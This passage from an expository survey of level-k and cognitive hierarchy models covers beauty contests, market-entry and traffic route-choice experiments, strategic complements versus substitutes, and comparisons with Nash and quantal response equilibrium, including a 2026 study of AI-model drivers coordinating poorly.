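points, or 0 if this is negative. Here θ is an unknown fact about the world, m is the average choice of the other players, λ works like p in the beauty contest, and r sets how much coordination matters compared with getting the fact right. Every player sees two equally reliable signals about θ. In some versions both signals are public, and in others one is private, so each player sees a different one.

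A player's best reply is (1 − r) times her estimate of θ plus rλ times the average she expects from the others. Suppose the two public signals are 0 and 100, so everyone's estimate of θ is 50, and let λ be 2/3. If r is 1, only coordination matters, and levels 0 to 3 choose 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8, as in the level-k beauty contest. If r is 0.5, they choose 50, 41.7, 38.9 and 38.0, and the equilibrium is 37.5. These choices are much closer together, so a player's level is harder to identify and matters less.

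When players have private signals, each must also guess what the others have seen. A player who wants to match the others should give more weight to the public signal, because she knows they have seen it too. Each further step of reasoning increases that weight. With r at 0.8 and λ at 1, a level-1 player gives the public signal 70% of the weight, a level-2 player 78% and an equilibrium player 83%. Shapiro and colleagues found that people gave the public signal less weight than in equilibrium, as the level-k model predicts.

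The predicted average was right, but individual choices fitted poorly. Many people matched a level-k prediction only when both signals were public and the coordination motive was strong, the conditions closest to the ordinary beauty contest. Under those conditions, people who started at a given level tended to stay there or move up. With a private signal, very few people matched any level, even when the coordination motive was strong, and those who did at first often dropped to a lower level or stopped matching any.

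Shapiro and colleagues also fitted both models by maximum likelihood. The models usually predicted choices better than equilibrium did, especially when all information was public. The two performed similarly, but the CH model had a slightly higher log-likelihood despite using fewer parameters.

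## How well do the models fit market-entry and congestion experiments?

A model of limited reasoning has to explain why first-time entry comes so close to equilibrium, and also the small, regular errors that remain.

### What people do in entry games

How closely entry followed capacity looked like magic to Kahneman in 1988. Crawford and colleagues also find it surprising that his subjects, and those in a later experiment by Rapoport and Seale (2002), came closer to capacity than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. In that equilibrium, everyone enters with the same probability, so the average number of entrants is about right, but chance makes the number too high in some rounds and too low in others.

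Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and James Sundali ran many of the laboratory studies of this game. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, used groups of 20 people. On each trial everyone knew the capacity and decided whether to enter, and an entrant's payoff fell steadily as more people entered. The number of entrants quickly came to match the Nash equilibrium, although individuals followed very different rules. In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1995), Rapoport, Seale and Sundali varied the capacity at random and gave players who stayed out a gain in some conditions and a loss in others. The number of entrants matched equilibrium in both cases, and practice did not reduce the differences between individuals.

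Seale and Olson (2001), in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, found that entry still tracked capacity when players differed from one another or were unsure of the capacity. Players coordinated less well when the game included "legitimation", the idea that a new kind of business gains acceptance as more firms join it. *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity* reports that entry in a smaller game, with six players and an entry fee, depended heavily on the capacity, the fee and whether the groups stayed together.

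Camerer and colleagues also note that, compared with equilibrium, too many people enter when capacity is low and too few when it is high.

### How the CH model produces this pattern

To derive the model's predictions, Camerer and colleagues assume a group so large that no single player affects the total. Let d be the capacity as a fraction of all players. The payoff is 1 for entering when there is room and 0.5 for staying out, so a player should enter if she expects the fraction of players who enter to be below d.

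Level-0 players enter half the time, whatever the capacity d. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter, so she enters only if d is above 0.5.

A level-2 player thinks that a share 1/(1 + τ) of the others are at level 0 and a share τ/(1 + τ) are at level 1. If d is below 0.5, she expects half of the level-0 players and none of the level-1 players to enter, for a total share of 0.5/(1 + τ). If d is above 0.5, she expects all the level-1 players to enter as well, which raises the total to (0.5 + τ)/(1 + τ). With τ at 1.5, these totals are 0.2 and 0.8. She enters when d is greater than the total she expects, so she enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, and stays out otherwise.

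The next table shows the result of the same reasoning for a group of twelve with τ = 1.5. The last column gives the level-k prediction for the same shares of players at each level.

| Capacity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Expected entrants, CH | Expected entrants, level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Out | Out | In | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Out | In | Out | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 6 | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | 6.0 | 6.0 |
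| 8 | In | Out | In | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 | In | In | Out | 9.2 | 7.0 |

The middle columns show the choices of players in the CH model. As in the experiments, expected entry in the model rises with capacity but is too high at capacities of 2 and 4 and too low at 8 and 10. The errors come mainly from the level-0 players, who make up 22% of the group and enter half the time even when there is almost no room.

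The rise is not guaranteed for every τ. Just below d = 0.5, level-1 players stay out, and the players above them want to take their places. Just above 0.5, level-1 players enter, and the players above them want to stay out. Entry therefore drops as d passes 0.5 unless the level-1 players are at least as numerous as everyone above them put together. In the Poisson distribution, this condition is

τe^(−τ) ≥ 1 − e^(−τ) − τe^(−τ), or e^τ ≤ 1 + 2τ,

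which holds for τ up to about 1.25. Below that value, predicted entry never falls as capacity rises, though it moves in steps and stays flat between them.

The recommended τ of 1.5 is above the limit, but in a very large group the drop is less than half a percentage point and occurs only when the capacity is almost exactly half the group. Camerer and colleagues suggest looking for the drop with at least 100 players and capacities just below and just above half the group.

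In the level-k model, a level-2 player enters if capacity d is below 0.5, because she expects nobody else to enter, and stays out if d is above 0.5, because she expects everybody else to enter. Level 3 then behaves like level 1, level 4 like level 2, and so on. Across all levels, the predicted entry rate is therefore the same for every capacity below half, then jumps to another constant rate above half. Camerer and colleagues count this against the model, because real entry rises smoothly with capacity.

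Crawford and colleagues reply that the predicted jump in entry disappears if players make logit errors. Most of the entry data come from games in which each additional entrant lowers the payoff a little. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter, so she expects to lose more by entering when the capacity is 2 than when it is 4, and she makes that mistake less often. The smooth rise in entry is therefore evidence against a level-k model with exact best responses, but not against one with noisy responses.

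Different levels of reasoning can also explain why groups come closer to capacity than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. Crawford and colleagues use a two-person game with room for one entrant. If exactly one player enters, she earns a, which is more than 1, and the other earns 1. Otherwise both earn nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability a/(1 + a). If a is 3, each enters 75% of the time, and exactly one enters 37.5% of the time. In the level-k model, levels 1 and 3 enter and levels 2 and 4 stay out. If 60% of the population is at level 1 or 3, exactly one player enters 48% of the time. Coordination is better because a level-2 player acts as if she had already seen a level-1 player enter. If everyone were at the same level, coordination would always fail.

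### The test with 48 students

Camerer and colleagues tested the CH model with four groups of twelve students, two groups from Caltech and two from a nearby community college. Each group played five entry games, with capacities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and got no feedback between games. The payoffs were the ones given above, in dollars, so a player who stayed out earned 50 cents.

The best-fitting τ was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.07), the lowest estimate among the five data sets, which did not include the beauty contests. The next table compares the fit of this τ with that of equilibrium and that of a τ estimated from the other four data sets.

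| Prediction | Log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| CH, τ estimated from the entry games | −150 | 0.0005 |
| CH, τ estimated from the other games | −154 | 0.0046 |
| Nash equilibrium | −154 | 0.0049 |

With its own τ, the model typically predicts the share of entrants to within about two percentage points, compared with seven for equilibrium. The two log-likelihoods differ little because equilibrium already predicts these choices well. Assuming that everyone enters with probability one half would give a log-likelihood of about −166 for the 240 choices.

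With a τ taken from other games, the model's advantage nearly vanishes. This is the fairer test of the claim that one τ of about 1.5 explains both beauty contests and entry games, since a single τ is meant to predict new games without being fitted to them. The model did slightly better as a source of advice. A player who best-responded to its forecasts, again with τ taken from other games, would have gained 17% of the most she could have gained by knowing what everyone else would do, compared with 3% for equilibrium forecasts.

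Despite this failure, predictions do not get steadily worse as τ rises from 0.73 to 1.5. When the capacity is 2, the model's rules imply 2.9 entrants at τ = 0.73, 2.2 at τ = 1, 1.8 at τ = 1.2 and 2.8 at τ = 1.5. The number rises again because level-3 players switch from staying out to entering once τ is about 1.4. When the capacity is 4, the model predicts 4.4 entrants at all four values of τ. We could therefore infer little about τ from even an exact count of entrants at these capacities.

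There is good evidence that one rule can account for both beauty contests and entry games, but much weaker evidence that a single value of τ fits both. The best-fitting τ in the entry games is about half the recommended value, and a τ taken from other data did little better than equilibrium.

### Other explanations of the same pattern

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the noisy version of equilibrium, produces the same errors without any levels of reasoning. Suppose twelve players face a capacity of 2, and each additional entrant lowers every entrant's payoff by the same amount. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player enters with probability 1/11, which makes entering and staying out equally good. But a noisy player picks each of two equally good options half the time. Entry therefore rises above 1/11 until entering is bad enough that most of the noisy players stay out.

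By the same reasoning, QRE predicts entry below equilibrium when capacity is high. If the precision multiplied by the payoff loss from each extra entrant equals 1, it predicts about 2.5 entrants at a capacity of 2 and 8.7 at a capacity of 10, compared with 1.1 and 9.8 in equilibrium.

*Cognitive Hierarchy* reports that the Poisson-CH model fitted better than QRE across the games it studied, but in entry games the two are hard to tell apart from the total number of entrants alone. Individual choices are more useful because in the simplest QRE everyone follows the same rule, so any differences between players are due to chance. Rapoport and his colleagues found large differences that did not fade with practice, which counts against this version of QRE.

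The individual choices don't clearly support the CH model either. In Rapoport, Seale and Winter's (2000) experiment with two markets, most players came to use a cutoff, entering one of the markets whenever the combined capacity was above some number. A level-1 player in the CH model also uses a cutoff, but a level-2 player doesn't. With τ at 1.5, she enters at a capacity of 4 out of 12, stays out at 8 and enters again at 10. However, the cutoffs appeared only with experience, and the CH model describes first attempts.

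Rapoport, Seale and Winter explained their results with a reinforcement learning model, in which people become more likely to repeat choices that paid well. Learning is a natural explanation when people play many trials, because some entrants to a crowded market learn to stay out next time. But it can't explain the choices of the 48 students, who got no feedback, or the first attempts that surprised Kahneman. The smaller experiment is therefore a better test of the CH model than the larger, more famous ones.

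Overconfidence is another possible reason for excess entry. In experiments by Camerer and Lovallo (1999), too many people entered when success depended on skill and the participants had volunteered knowing this. But the basic entry game involves no skill. Overrating one's skill should also lead to excess entry at every capacity, whereas people enter too rarely when capacity is high. Players in the CH model are instead overconfident about their depth of reasoning, which can lead them to stay out as well as to enter.

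### Choosing a road in the laboratory

In route-choice games, unlike market-entry games, congestion affects the payoff of every option. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of students using that road. With twelve students on the main road and six on the side road, both roads take 30 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

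In six of the twelve sessions, students learned only their own travel time, and in the other six they learned the times on both roads. The average number on the side road was 5.98 when students learned only their own time and 6.06 when they learned both, almost exactly the equilibrium number. But the number kept fluctuating, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session, and students were still changing roads at the end. If everyone had randomised as in the symmetric equilibrium, the standard deviation would have been 1.98 and road changes would have been 72% more frequent. As in Kahneman's experiments, the groups coordinated better than they would have by randomising independently.

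Selten and his colleagues also classified how students responded to their last payoff. A direct responder changes roads after a bad payoff and stays after a good one. A contrary responder leaves after a good payoff because she expects that payoff to attract other drivers. About 44% of the students were direct responders, 14% were contrary and 42% were neither.

The contrary responders look like players who reason one step further than the direct responders, but Selten and colleagues warn that these habits may be learned. In their simulation, players could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily, and they came to favour whichever strategy had paid best. The simulation reproduced the main results without any player forming beliefs about the others.

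*Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) describes another approach that doesn't use levels of reasoning. In the experiments, 312 people repeatedly chose among parallel routes in eight scenarios. The researchers found three patterns of switching that standard route-choice models could not fully explain, and accounted for them by assuming that people prefer certain routes and are reluctant to leave them.

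In the most recent laboratory experiment, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), twelve groups of 20 people chose 40 times between two identical roads. Before each choice, half the groups saw the previous day's travel times. The others saw a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, with a warning that many drivers might switch to it. Travel time averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, close to the 60 minutes an even split would give.

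This result doesn't test the CH model, because 20 people flipping coins would also average 62 minutes. When two roads are identical, random level-0 players already split evenly on average, so players at level 1 and above are indifferent between the roads. The individual choices are more informative, because some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded and others consistently avoided it. These tendencies varied almost three times as much as they would have if everyone had made independent choices with the same probabilities, and a person's behaviour in the first half of the session strongly predicted their behaviour in the second half. Many participants said they usually avoided the faster-looking road because they expected others to take it. These stable differences fit a population with several levels, but they also fit people with different habits.

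Ezaki and his colleagues also ran the game with 50 simulated drivers, each controlled by a separate call to the same AI language model. When the drivers received no report, almost all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. When they received the tip and the warning, about 96% stayed on one road, and the average journey took 95 minutes. A single driver who left the crowded road would have saved 69 minutes. Other AI models also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but did not always crowd onto one road. These simulations give no direct evidence about people, but they show how badly a group can coordinate when everyone reasons alike, as the level-k model predicts for a population at a single level.

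The same study put another 240 people into groups of 20 that included AI drivers, which continued to avoid the tipped road. People took it 65% of the time when there were five AI drivers, 83% when there were ten and 91% when there were fifteen. A player who correctly predicted the AI drivers' behaviour would also take the tipped road. But in the groups with ten or fifteen AI drivers, people took it only about 63% of the time in the first few rounds, and more often as the session went on. Most also misjudged the share of AI drivers, guessing 63% on average when it was actually 25%. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that learning from payoffs could explain the increase, even if people didn't understand the AI drivers' rule.

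### Adding levels to models of daily traffic

Transport researchers have long modelled how traffic changes from day to day, usually by assuming that drivers shift towards whichever route was quickest yesterday. Some now assume that drivers also anticipate each other. He and Peeta (2016), in *A marginal utility day-to-day traffic evolution model based on one-step strategic thinking*, assume that every driver uses one step of reasoning.

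Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics*, modelled drivers with different levels of reasoning. Level-0 drivers expect today's traffic to be the same as yesterday's and move towards quicker routes, whereas level-0 players in the original CH model choose at random. Level-1 drivers predict where the level-0 drivers will go and respond to the resulting travel times. Level-2 drivers do the same for a mixture of level-0 and level-1 drivers.

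Researchers fitted the model to real choices by 268 people, who picked one of three routes online on 26 consecutive days. On several early days, the route that had been second-quickest gained more users than the quickest one. Models in which drivers simply switch to the quickest route could not reproduce this. More than a third of the participants interviewed said they avoided routes they thought others would choose.

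The next table gives the estimated share of drivers at each level. The last column shows how far the three-level model raised the log-likelihood from that of a model with only level-0 drivers towards the highest possible value.

| Days used | Share at level 0, two-level model | Shares at levels 0, 1 and 2, three-level model | Gap closed by three-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 88% | 37%, 23%, 40% | 65% |
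| First 16 | 94% | 31%, 5%, 64% | 48% |
| All 25 | 90% | 31%, 5%, 64% | 37% |

Adding levels improved the fit significantly in every case. However, the statistical test treats all the choices as independent, even though the same people chose every day, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

The estimated share of drivers at each level is much less certain than the improvement in fit. Over all 25 days, the model with two levels puts 90% of drivers at level 0, but adding a third level reduces this to 31% and puts most drivers at level 2, so neither figure is a reliable count of how many people think ahead. The fit also got worse after day 16, when people's choices seemed to stop depending on the previous day's traffic. Shen and colleagues suspect that by then many participants had stopped trying to predict and were choosing at random.

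The rest of their analysis uses mathematics and simulation to show that anticipation can either stabilize or destabilize traffic. If higher-level drivers slightly underestimate how strongly others react to yesterday's travel times, traffic returns to equilibrium under a wider range of conditions. If they greatly overestimate it, traffic can settle into a pattern in which some drivers keep avoiding a quick route because they wrongly expect it to fill up. Nobody has yet observed this pattern in the experiment or on real roads, though Shen and his colleagues cite one field study of anticipation. Using road sensor data from after a bridge collapse in Minneapolis, He and Liu (2012) found that drivers avoided routes they expected to be congested before experiencing any congestion there.

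### Do firms think in levels?

Economists have also fitted CH models to firms' real decisions, where mistakes cost far more than they do in the lab. Crawford and colleagues describe two of these studies. In one, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) examined which local telephone markets firms entered after the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. In their model, a level-0 manager assumes that her firm will have the market to itself, a level-1 manager assumes that her competitors are level-0 managers, and so on.

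The CH model fitted the firms' choices much better than equilibrium with random errors in 1998 but only slightly better in 2002, and estimated levels rose between those years. This suggests that levels of reasoning matter most when a market is new, as they do in laboratory games. Managers with more experience or education tended to enter markets with fewer competitors, and their firms survived more often and earned more.

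Goldfarb and Yang (2009) used a similar model to study 2,233 internet service providers deciding in 1997 whether to offer faster modems. They estimated τ at 2.67, but this is not directly comparable with the laboratory estimates. A level-0 manager in their model tries to maximise profit, so she already reasons about as much as a level-1 player in the laboratory version. The model fitted no better than equilibrium with random errors, so these choices are weak evidence that managers reason in levels.

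Firms whose managers had higher estimated levels in 1997 were more likely to survive until 2007. Crawford and colleagues caution that the CH model makes this link hard to interpret. A higher-level manager in the model always has more accurate beliefs about her competitors, so the model has to attribute good entry decisions to a high level. It cannot represent a manager who reasons many steps ahead and loses money because she expects her competitors to do the same.

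## Why is play near equilibrium in entry games and far from it in beauty contests?

In a beauty contest, a player who expects others to guess high should guess high too. In an entry game, a player who expects many others to enter should stay out. Economists call choices strategic complements when each player wants to choose more as others choose more, and strategic substitutes when each player wants to choose less. Players who reason a few steps copy the mistakes they expect from others when choices are complements, but choose in the opposite direction when choices are substitutes, which partly cancels the mistakes.

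### How errors persist or cancel

Suppose a player expects the average choice to differ from equilibrium by D, and her best reply differs from it by bD. Her best reply is on the same side of equilibrium as the average she expects if b is positive, and on the opposite side if b is negative. In the 2/3 beauty contest, b is 2/3.

Entry games differ from ordinary beauty contests in many other ways, so a clean comparison needs two games that differ only in the sign of b. *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2019) uses such a pair. Players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to her target wins. Under complements, the target is 20 plus two thirds of the others' average. Under substitutes, it is 100 minus two thirds of the others' average. The equilibrium is 60 in both games.

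The next table shows what players choose if they aim at the target they expect, with τ at 1.5 and level-0 guesses averaging 50.

| Level | Complements, level-k | Complements, CH | Substitutes, level-k | Substitutes, CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 54.7 | 55.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 60 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 60 |
| Average of everyone | 53.9 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 60 |
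| Share of level-0 error left | 61% | 67% | 8% | 0% |

In the level-k model, a level-k player's error is b^k times the level-0 error. Weighting each level by its Poisson share gives an average error of

e^(−τ) × [1 + τb + (τb)²/2 + (τb)³/6 + …] = e^(−τ) × e^(τb) = e^(τ(b−1))

times the level-0 error. With τ at 1.5, this is e^(−0.5), or 61%, when b is 2/3, and e^(−2.5), or 8%, when b is −2/3.

The error in the CH model is exactly zero by coincidence. Level-1 players err two thirds as far as level-0 players, in the opposite direction, and there are 1.5 times as many of them, so the two groups' errors cancel. Players at level 2 and above therefore expect an average of 60 and choose 60. With b at −0.5, about 4% of the error would remain in the original direction, and with b at −0.9, about 4% would remain in the opposite direction. With b at −2/3 and τ at 1 instead of 1.5, about 10% would remain.

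Hanaki and colleagues proved that in a very large group, CH players are on average further from equilibrium under complements than under substitutes. Their proof covers any slope smaller than 1 and any distribution that includes every level. Under complements, all the errors have the same sign, so a player responds to the full average error. Under substitutes, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so she responds to a smaller average.

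Entry games work similarly, except that each player either enters or stays out. Suppose there is room for a third of a large group and τ is 1.5. Half of the level-0 players enter. Level-1 players stay out, which lowers entry among levels 0 and 1 to 20%. Level-2 players enter, which raises entry across levels 0 to 2 to 45%. Everyone above them stays out, so total entry is 36%. Camerer and colleagues call this "pseudo-sequential" because higher-level players act as if they were moving after the lower levels, although everyone moves at once.

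### Fehr and Tyran's pricing games

In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2008) studied how prices adjust to a change in the money supply that players know is coming. Groups of four repeatedly chose prices from 1 to 30. Under strategic complements, a player earned more by matching the others' prices, while under strategic substitutes, she earned more by pricing high when they priced low. Prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly under substitutes and slowly under complements. Players' expectations were also more rational under substitutes. Fehr and Tyran (2007) explain in a working paper that rational players amplify the effect of less rational ones under complements and weaken it under substitutes.

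The games also tested for money illusion, the failure to allow for inflation. The payoff tables listed nominal amounts, which players had to divide by the average price of the other three to find their real earnings. Camerer and colleagues applied the CH model with τ = 1.5, assuming players skip this division. The equilibrium price was 11 or 14, depending on a player's costs.

| Game | Equilibrium | Median price: actual, predicted | Standard deviation: actual, predicted |
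|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 11 | 21, 21 | 4.2, 4.7 |
| Complements | 14 | 22.5, 26 | 6.4, 6.2 |
| Substitutes | 11 | 11, 11 | 2.9, 7.3 |
| Substitutes | 14 | 14, 14 | 4.1, 7.8 |

The model predicts three of the four medians exactly. In this account, money illusion pushes level-1 players' prices up into the 20s under complements, and higher-level players follow them. The model fits poorly if it assumes that no players have money illusion, or that only those at level 2 and above are free of it.

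To get this fit, Camerer and colleagues had to assume that a level-1 player treats the level-0 players' prices as perfectly correlated, so that the others' average is equally likely to be any price from 1 to 30. An average of 25 or more then has a 20% chance, compared with only 3% if three players chose independently at random. They suggest, plausibly, that people treat one random player as representative of the whole group, but they adopted the assumption because it fitted the data. They also report that a similar assumption improves the fit in beauty contests.

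The model also predicts about twice the price variation observed under substitutes. The best-fitting τ is 0.6 under complements and 2.6 under substitutes, so a single τ hides a large difference. Fehr and Tyran point out that misjudging the others costs more in the substitutes game, which may have made people think harder. If so, errors cancelling out only partly explains why the substitutes group did better.

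Another explanation is that some numbers stood out in the payoff tables. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018), a preprint, reports that changing which numbers stood out reduced the gap in initial price adjustment by 59%. The remaining gap seemed to arise because participants saw fewer strategies as worth considering under strategic substitutes.

### Beauty contests with negative feedback

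Beauty contests are a simpler test because players need no payoff tables. In *Guessing with negative feedback*, Sutan and Willinger (2009) found that guesses were closer to equilibrium when they were strategic substitutes than when they were strategic complements, while the average depth of reasoning, estimated with the CH model, was the same in both. We would expect this if people think equally hard in both contests and the structure of the game causes the difference in guesses.

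In *Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations*, an earlier version of the work, Sutan and Willinger (2005) had nine groups of eight students play the substitutes contest for ten rounds. The first-round average was 56.5, and from the fifth round on, more than 82% of guesses were between 58.7 and 61.1. Four groups that played a complements contest with the same equilibrium were still below 60 in the last round.

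Sutan and Willinger suggest that substitutes help people locate the equilibrium. In the substitutes contest, a player who deletes guesses that cannot win rules out everything below 33, then everything above 78, then everything below 48, switching sides of the equilibrium each time. But two rounds of deletion in the complements contest leave the same range, 33 to 78, so people who only delete guesses that cannot win would narrow the range equally fast in both contests.

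Their 2005 estimates of τ are also puzzling. They report 1.55 for the contest above, but at that value the CH model predicts an average of almost exactly 60. A τ between 0.5 and 0.6 would fit the actual average of 56.5.

Hanaki and colleagues ran the largest test, with 1,432 students at a French business school. Each student played both contests once, with no feedback in between, in a group whose size was either fixed or unknown to them. The next table shows the average distance from 60 in the first contest each student played.

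| Group size | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 25.3 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| Unknown | 21.0 | 15.5 |

The gap is statistically significant in groups of five or more and when students did not know the group size, but not in smaller groups. Comparing each student's two guesses gives the same result.

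In groups of two, the two contests are the same game, so there should be no gap between them. Let y₁ and y₂ be the players' guesses minus 60. Under complements, player 1 wins if |y₁ − ⅔y₂| < |y₂ − ⅔y₁|. Squaring both sides and cancelling leaves y₁² < y₂², so whoever is closer to 60 wins. Under substitutes the minus signs become plus signs, and the result is the same.

The table is also evidence against the level-k model with exact replies. In that model, each level is equally far from 60 in both contests, and only the group average differs. The CH model predicts that individuals will be closer to 60 under substitutes, as they were in the larger groups. However, Hanaki and colleagues found in simulations that a level-k model with noisy replies also predicts this.

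The size of the gap is harder to explain. With τ at 1.5 and a large group, the CH model with exact replies predicts average distances from 60 of about 10 under complements and 8 under substitutes. In groups of eight, the students' average under substitutes was 9.2, close to the prediction, but under complements it was 23.4. Picking whole numbers at random would give an average distance of about 26. Most of the gap therefore comes from guesses under complements, which were far more scattered than the model predicts.

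Adding noise to the CH model does not explain the results for small groups either. In Hanaki and colleagues' simulations, the noisy version predicts a gap with three or more players, but the students showed one only with five or more. In small groups, guesses in both contests were spread over the whole range, with spikes at 50 and 60. Hanaki and colleagues suspect that people think differently when they face only two or three others.

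### When replies overshoot

Errors cancel neatly only if players' replies are no larger than the errors they respond to. When b is below −1, replies are larger, so each level misses equilibrium by more than the one before. In the market described earlier, a firm whose 20 rivals each make one unit too much wants to make ten units less, so b is −10. A level-2 firm in the level-k model, expecting each rival to make ten units less, wants to make 100 units more.

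The formula for the average error is misleading in such games. With b at −3 and τ at 1.5, it gives an average error below 1% of the starting error, but only because a few players at very high levels make enormous errors that offset everyone else's. If nobody reasoned beyond level 4, the average error would be nearly twice the starting one.

Koriyama and Ozkes propose an "inclusive" cognitive hierarchy, in which a level-k player believes the others are spread over levels 0 to k, including her own. The next table applies the three models to the firm with 20 rivals, with τ at 1.5. It shows how many units above or below equilibrium each firm would want to make if output could fall below zero.

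| Level | Level-k | CH | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −0.57 |
| 2 | +100 | +56 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −1,000 | −135 | −0.04 |

An inclusive level-1 firm thinks 40% of its rivals are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1. Since it expects the level-1 rivals to cut output too, it needs to cut only a little. Koriyama and Ozkes proved that as the group grows and replies become ever steeper, the choices of inclusive players at level 2 and above converge to equilibrium. Under the same conditions, the errors of level-k and CH players grow without limit, which Koriyama and Ozkes argue goes against the spirit of cognitive hierarchy models.

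### Do people allow for others like themselves?

Koriyama and Ozkes tested the models with 140 people in a voting game. The cards in a box were either 60% blue or 60% yellow. Each member of a group of 5, 9 or 19 saw ten cards from it and voted for a colour. If the majority was right, everyone earned 900 points for a mostly blue box or 200 for a mostly yellow one.

A vote matters only when the others are evenly split. If the others vote blue too readily, an even split suggests that the box is yellow, so the best reply is to lean towards yellow. This evidence is stronger in larger groups, which makes best replies steeper.

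The researchers described each person by a cutoff, roughly the number of blue cards she needed to see before voting blue. A cutoff of 0 means always voting blue, and 10 means always voting yellow. They assumed that level-0 players always vote blue, and did not look for anyone above level 2. The results for groups of five were:

| Model | Level-1 cutoff | Level-2 cutoff | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
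| Level-k | 10 | 0 | −415 |
| CH | 10 | 1.8 | −366 |
| Equilibrium with noise | – | – | −223 |
| Inclusive | 4.5 | 4.3 | −191 |

The actual average was 4.0, and nobody had a cutoff above 8 at these payoffs. The models ranked in the same order in the larger groups. The level-k and CH models failed because they predict that many people will always vote yellow.

The inclusive model's advantage depends partly on the assumption about level 0. If level-0 players have a neutral cutoff of 5, the level-k model fits slightly better than the inclusive one in groups of 19. But when each model uses the level-0 assumption that gives it the best fit, the inclusive model fits best at every group size.

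Koriyama and Ozkes reject equilibrium partly because it predicts that cutoffs rise with group size, but the average cutoff fell slightly, from 4.03 to 3.98. The same objection applies to their own model, whose fitted levels imply an average cutoff of about 4.0 in groups of five and 4.7 in groups of 19.

In a questionnaire after the experiment, 96% of participants said they had at least sometimes thought others in their group were using exactly the same reasoning. They had no financial reason to answer carefully, but their answers agree with Halevy and colleagues' finding that many people do not assume their opponents reason less than they do.

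Camerer and colleagues had rejected this change in 2004, partly because the modeller would have to find an equilibrium within every level. They also reported that it fitted their five data sets worse, but conceded that it would help with the three games from Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment in which no level of the CH model chooses the equilibrium option.

Both results may be right, since Camerer and colleagues' data came mostly from small games in which best replies cannot diverge. Koriyama and Ozkes expect the change to matter little in beauty contests and entry games. In entry games it may even worsen the fit. With τ at 1.5 and a large group, the inclusive model predicts that entry will exactly equal capacity whenever there is room for between about 11% and 89% of the players. It would then miss most of the excess entry at low capacities that the CH model explains, though with a lower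 τ it would capture some of it.

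## Do the models predict play better than equilibrium and quantal response?

Nash equilibrium is a weak benchmark for these models because it often assigns zero probability to options that many people choose. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a stronger benchmark. It allows for mistakes, has only one parameter, and doesn't use levels of reasoning.

### Correct beliefs and noisy choices

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed QRE in 1995. Every player gives a logit response, as in Stahl and Wilson's model, but responds to what the others actually do, including their mistakes. Because the players' choice probabilities depend on each other, a computer has to search for a set of probabilities that reproduces itself. As the precision λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. When a game has several QREs at the same λ, researchers usually take the one they reach by starting from random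 play and gradually raising λ.

In the invented three-option game used earlier for Stahl and Wilson's types, the QRE with λ at 0.2 has everyone picking A about 52% of the time, B 46% and C 1%. Against an opponent who plays this way, A earns about 54.9 points on average, B 54.3 and C 36.1. The logit response to those payoffs is again 52%, 46% and 1%, so players' beliefs about each other are correct.

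In the CH model, players above level 0 choose the best response to their beliefs, but their beliefs about other players are wrong. With τ at 1.5, the model predicts 47% A, 45% B and 7% C in the same game. CH drops equilibrium theory's assumption of correct beliefs and quantal response drops its assumption of error-free choice, yet they predict nearly the same totals here. The only equilibrium without randomising has everyone choosing C.

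### The CH model against Nash equilibrium

Camerer and colleagues compared their model with Nash equilibrium in 33 small matrix games and 22 games with equilibria in which players randomise. The matrix games came from Stahl and Wilson, Cooper and Van Huyck, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Each cell below gives the mean squared error of the predicted shares, followed in brackets by its square root, which is roughly the size of a typical error in percentage points.

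| Data set | Nash equilibrium | CH, τ fitted to this data set | CH, τ fitted to the other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 0.088 (30) | 0.033 (18) | 0.042 (20) |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 0.204 (45) | 0.015 (12) | 0.034 (18) |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 0.137 (37) | 0.010 (10) | 0.024 (15) |
| Games with randomised equilibria | 0.039 (20) | 0.018 (13) | 0.022 (15) |

The last column is the fairest test, and the CH model predicts best in every row. Its advantage is largest in the matrix games, where equilibrium often predicts that everyone or no one will choose an option. Many of those predictions are off by more than 50 points, while the CH model is usually off by less than 20 for the same options. Its advantage is much smaller where equilibrium spreads people over several options.

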